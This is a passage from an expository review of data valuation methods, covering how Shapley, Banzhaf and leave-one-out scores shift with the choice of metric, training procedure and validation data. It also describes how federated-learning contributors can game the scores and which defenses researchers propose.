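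Diehl and Wilson measured the effect on three classification and two regression tasks. They rescaled the Shapley values so that the average payout was one unit, then compared each person's best and worst payouts. On a credit dataset, changing only the treatment of coalitions smaller than a tenth of the dataset could shift the median person's payout by about 5 units, and some people's by up to 15. Random groups containing a tenth of the data could also gain, so the individual changes did not fully cancel out.

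Small coalitions can matter this much because the first few examples often change a model most. Suppose 1,000 examples together raise accuracy by 40 percentage points, so the average Shapley value is 0.04 points. Coalitions of fewer than 100 other examples get a tenth of the weight in each Shapley value. An example that adds 2 points more than average to those coalitions therefore gains 0.2 points, which is five times the average Shapley value. It loses nearly all of this gain if the analyst sets the value of small coalitions to zero.

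Banzhaf rankings were much steadier than Shapley rankings under this change, because a random half of the data is almost never that small. They were no steadier when Diehl and Wilson changed the metric's scale or the penalty for errors. Across all datasets and all three kinds of change, 2% to 5% of the data points switched between being kept and being dropped by a filter that removes the lowest-ranked 10%. These figures compare the best and worst choice for each point, so they show what a biased evaluator could achieve rather than how much two honest evaluators would typically disagree.

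Leave-one-out does not use small coalitions, and its ranking stays the same under any increasing transformation f of the value v. Player i ranks above player j exactly when v(N∖{i}) is less than v(N∖{j}), and f preserves that inequality. The transformation still changes the sizes of the leave-one-out scores, and a new cost ratio can change the ranking.

### When accuracy and F1 disagree

Changing the metric can have an even larger effect, because it can turn a training example's contribution from negative to positive. Suppose 20 of 100 test cases are positive. A model labels ten cases positive and is right about eight of them. After training on one more example, it labels 24 cases positive and is right about 14. Its accuracy falls from 86% to 84%, but its F1 score, which ignores correct negative answers, rises from 0.53 to 0.64.

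In *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, Tamine, Vono, Heymann and Loiseau compared rankings on eight datasets with 100 training and 50 test examples each. They used the same model, test data and sampled orders for every metric. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation between the scores under accuracy and those under F1 or log-loss, which penalizes confident wrong predictions.

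| Dataset | Shapley, F1 | Banzhaf, F1 | Shapley, log-loss | Banzhaf, log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.97 | −0.59 | 0.18 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | 0.94 | −0.53 | 0.14 |
| Credit | −0.47 | 0.87 | −0.59 | 0.38 |
| Heart | 0.64 | 0.96 | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Wind | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| CPU | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.55 | −0.53 |
| 2dplanes | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.58 | −0.01 |

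A correlation of −0.47 means that nearly three-quarters of the pairs of examples are ranked in opposite orders by accuracy and F1. The rankings under the two metrics agreed more with Banzhaf values than with Shapley values on every dataset except Pol. Tamine and colleagues attribute this to coalition size. On Titanic, an example's effects on the quantities behind the two metrics agree most in medium-sized coalitions, which have most of the Banzhaf weight. On Breast, they agree at all sizes, so the choice of semivalue makes little difference.

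This advantage does not extend to log-loss. No Banzhaf correlation between accuracy and log-loss exceeds 0.38, and five of the eight are lower than the Shapley ones. An auditor who switches to Banzhaf scores can therefore expect them to protect against arbitrary choices about small coalitions, but not against the choice of metric in general.

The training procedure is another choice. In federated learning, several organizations, called clients, train on their own data and send model updates to a server, which combines them. *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, Biczok and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of combining the updates of five clients. The method clearly affected scores based on how similar each client's update was to the combined one. The evidence that it affected estimated Shapley values is weak, because most differences were not statistically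 significant. The Shapley estimates also reflected data quality poorly. Under standard averaging, a client with completely random labels scored 0.189, while a client with correct labels scored 0.203, and both scores varied by about 0.03 between runs.

### Contributors who misreport during the valuation

Federated learning also gives contributors a way to influence v(S). The server has no access to their data, so the contributors have to do the retraining on different subsets themselves, and they might not use the data they are supposed to. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows how a contributor can exploit this.

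Suppose client A owns two blocks of data, a₁ and a₂, and client B owns one block, b. If A's score is the sum of its blocks' Shapley values, it equals

$$\phi_A = \tfrac23 v(N) + \tfrac13 v(a_1a_2) + \tfrac16\bigl[v(a_1) + v(a_2)\bigr] - \tfrac13 v(b) - \tfrac16\bigl[v(a_1b) + v(a_2b)\bigr].$$

A takes part in the last two runs, and both have negative weights in A's score, so A benefits if their values are low. If each block adds 0.3 to the value and A participates honestly, A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.3. If A ruins those two runs so that their values fall from 0.6 to 0, its score rises to 0.8 and B's falls to 0.1. The final model is unaffected, because the server trained it before the valuation started.

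Any linear rule can be written as a similar weighted sum of coalition values, so the attack applies to the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value, Beta Shapley and leave-one-out. Zheng and colleagues tested it with three clients and 11 or 12 blocks of data, in 90 runs with a randomly chosen attacker. The clients held different records, different features of the same records, or data that differed in both ways. The table shows how much the attacker's score rose.

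| Rule | Different records | Different features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 139% | 106% | 210% |
| Raw Banzhaf | 348% | 81% | 262% |
| Leave-one-out | 53,265% | 5,539% | 9,738% |
| Beta Shapley, α = 4, β = 1 | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Truth-Shapley | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The leave-one-out percentages are so large partly because the honest scores were close to zero. Still, the attacker's score in the first column rose from about 0.004 to about 2, a larger absolute increase than under any other rule. An attacker with several blocks still takes part in every run that leaves out one of its own. In the example with A and B, ruining the same two runs raises A's leave-one-out total from 0.6 to 1.8. Leave-one-out is therefore the rule most exposed to this kind of misreporting, even though its ranking is the safest from a change of scale.

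Beta Shapley resisted the attack in two of the three settings. In those two, the attacker could only make runs worse, and there was no coalition where doing so would raise the attacker's score without also raising the other clients' scores. Beta Shapley failed in the first setting, where the attacker could also improve some runs by using more of its data than the server had asked for.

Zheng and colleagues prove that a linear rule removes the incentive to misreport only if runs with part of a client's data have no effect on that client's total or on the other clients' combined total. Runs with all of its data must not count against it or in favor of the others. Their own rule, Truth-Shapley, first calculates Shapley values with whole clients as players. A's total becomes

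$$\tfrac12\bigl[v(a_1a_2) + v(N) - v(b)\bigr] = 0.6,$$

which A cannot raise by ruining runs that use only one of its blocks. A second Shapley calculation then divides each client's total among its blocks.

The rule keeps linearity and efficiency but drops symmetry between blocks that belong to different clients, so two equally useful blocks can get different scores if different clients own them. The number of training runs still grows exponentially with the number of clients and the number of blocks per client. But with three clients and four blocks each, the calculation uses 176 coalitions, compared with 4,096 for ordinary Shapley values of all 12 blocks.

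Treating each client as one player also brings back the incentive to split a dataset among several accounts. Adding up the scores of individual examples removes that incentive, but in federated learning A can exploit that rule, as described above. A platform that holds all the data can avoid this conflict because contributors take no part in the retraining.

The proof also assumes that each client believes its full, honest dataset is best for the model. This excludes a client that wants to damage the final model and collect a high score for its data, a case Zheng and colleagues leave open. Pejo and colleagues review earlier research showing that an audited party can also make explanations of its model misleading.

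### Noise and selection in the evaluation data

The value function usually measures performance on a held-out validation set. Since semivalues are linear, the choice of validation cases determines how much each kind of contribution counts. Suppose one page lets a model answer 60 of 100 validation questions and another page lets it answer the other 40. Their scores are 0.6 and 0.4 under every semivalue. Replacing 30 questions of the first kind with 30 of the second changes the scores to 0.3 and 0.7.

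Even random changes to validation data can shift Shapley values systematically. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, added random noise to the features of validation cases, as an organization might do to protect people's privacy, and then computed Shapley values for a k-nearest-neighbors classifier. As the noise increased, the training examples' values shrank towards zero and fewer of them were positive. This happened with both artificial data and real data on credit-card customers.

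These Shapley values depend on how the training examples rank by distance from each validation case. Noise moves a validation case and changes that ranking. Shen and colleagues found that, for cases near the boundary between two classes, positive and negative contributions tended to cancel, which narrowed the range of scores. Noise in cases far from the boundary did more to reduce the number of positive scores. With two validation cases, about 700 fewer training examples had positive scores when both were far from the boundary, compared with 300 to 500 fewer in the other combinations.

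How shrinking scores affect payments depends on the contract. If a platform pays a fixed price per unit of score, every payment falls. If it divides a fixed budget by score, reducing all scores by the same proportion leaves payments unchanged, but contributors whose scores become negative may still lose their payments.

Shen and colleagues propose rescaling the contributions from boundary and non-boundary cases separately, then shifting the result to restore the original share of positive scores. On six real datasets, this brought the spread of the scores and the share that were positive much closer to their noise-free values. However, the correction takes its targets from a clean validation set, and anyone with such a set could compute the scores from it directly. Matching the overall distribution also doesn't show that each example's original score has been recovered.

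Contributors who know the validation data can exploit it to manipulate scores. Pejo and colleagues tested this in federated learning, assuming that the attacker could also see the other clients' updates. Clients who tuned their updates to the full validation set raised their own scores. Access to only 1% to 3% of the set was enough to lower a competitor's score.

### Fixing the value function in advance

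An evaluator has less room for manipulation if the parties agree on v before anyone calculates a score. The agreement should specify the metric, the training procedure for coalitions of every size, the costs of different errors, the validation data and the treatment of failed runs. Diehl and Wilson suggest recording the whole process, reaching agreement among those affected, or setting standards for particular fields. They warn that transparency alone may not be enough, because an evaluator can openly publish a biased choice. An evaluator who already has the data can also try several value functions in private and propose the most favorable one.

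An evaluator can prove cryptographically that it followed the agreed calculation. *ZK-Value* (2026) does this with zero-knowledge proofs, which keep the data behind the calculation private. The system computes Shapley values for a nearest-neighbors classifier, which requires no retraining. Such a proof cannot establish that the validation set is representative or that the classifier is a good substitute for the model under audit, and it doesn't stop contributors from distorting what they submit. For example, Pejo and colleagues consider a client that hosts the server and cannot tamper with a verified score calculation but can still manipulate its own update.

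Publishing v also means contributors can tailor their data to score well on it. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes ways to measure when the design of an evaluation or audit rewards gaming over real improvement. One response is to publish the rules but keep the validation cases secret until everyone has submitted their data.

### Reporting scores for a range of value functions

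An auditor can also report how the scores change under several reasonable choices of v. The methods a biased evaluator could use to find the most favorable value function can also find each contributor's highest and lowest scores across these choices. If a contributor ranks near the top under all of them, the choice of v matters little for that contributor.

Tamine and colleagues provide a test for many classification metrics at once. They approximate each metric as a weighted sum of two quantities, the share of test cases that are true positives and the share that the model labels positive. Every training example has a score for each quantity, which places it as a point on a plane. Each metric corresponds to a direction in the plane, and the ranking under that metric is the order of the points along that direction. Their robustness measure is

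$$R_p = \frac{\text{average angle to the nearest direction with } p \text{ swapped pairs}}{\pi/4}.$$

R ranges from 0 to 1, and a higher value means that the metric can change more before p pairs of examples swap places in the ranking. With 100 examples there are 4,950 pairs, so 500 swaps lower Kendall's correlation by about 0.2. On the Credit dataset with p = 1,000, R was 0.36 under Shapley and 0.97 under Banzhaf. Once the auditor has both sets of scores, computing R requires no more training runs.

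Two metrics can disagree even when R is high. On Pol, R for 500 swaps was higher under Banzhaf than under Shapley (0.19 against 0.09), but the accuracy and F1 rankings agreed less under Banzhaf. R reaches its maximum when all the points lie on one line through the origin, and metrics on opposite sides of the perpendicular direction then give exactly opposite rankings. The two-quantity method doesn't cover log-loss, which caused some of the largest disagreements in the table.

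A range is more useful for an audit finding than for a payment, which needs a single number. Whoever chooses which value functions the range covers can leave out unfavorable ones, so the parties also need to agree on that set in advance.

### Giving the evaluation data to an independent party

Contributors cannot tailor their data to validation cases they have never seen. Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, prove that secret validation data can make honesty the best strategy under certain conditions. A trusted mediator holds the validation set T* and gives each coalition the value

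$$v(S) = \log p(T^* \mid D_S) - \log p(T^*),$$

where D_S is the coalition's data. The value is high when the data make the validation cases more probable under an agreed Bayesian model, which represents its uncertainty as probabilities.

The expected log score is highest when a model's confidence is accurate. If a contributor believes that 70% of cases are positive, it expects a log score of −0.61 from a model that predicts 70% and −0.76 from one that predicts 90%. Submitting several copies of the same data tends to make a model overconfident, so the contributor expects a lower score from doing so. The argument extends to semivalues because a contributor's data affect only the coalitions that include the contributor, and those coalitions all have nonnegative weights in the contributor's semivalue.

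The proof assumes that everyone agrees on the model, that each contributor believes the others are honest, and that each contributor has only one identity. The guarantee covers expected scores, so a dishonest submission can still score higher than an honest one on a particular validation set. Sim and colleagues say that accuracy may not give the same guarantee, because a contributor can alter the model's probabilities without changing its most likely answers.

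Fixed budgets cause a further problem because the proof fails if the mediator divides all scores by a number that depends on the submissions, such as the largest score. The mediator has to set the scaling factor beforehand, and capping payments weakens the incentive. In one test with a cap of 0.06, a contributor who submitted three copies of its data earned the same maximum payment as an honest one.

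In experiments with three contributors, honest submission gave a higher average Shapley value than any of five dishonest strategies, including duplicating data and adding noise. But when Sim and colleagues added a lot of noise to the validation outcomes, contributors could increase the value of their data by withholding half of it or making it noisier. Both changes made the model less certain, which suited the noisy outcomes better. An independent holder of the validation set therefore has to check its quality as well as keep it secret.

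If no independent validation set exists, Sim and colleagues set aside part of each contributor's data to evaluate the others. No contributor's reward depends on its own set-aside data, so honesty still maximizes its expected reward if the others are honest. But two equally useful contributors can receive different rewards because they are evaluated on different validation sets. A malicious contributor can also reduce the others' rewards, as one did to both honest contributors in the experiments by adding mislabeled synthetic data.
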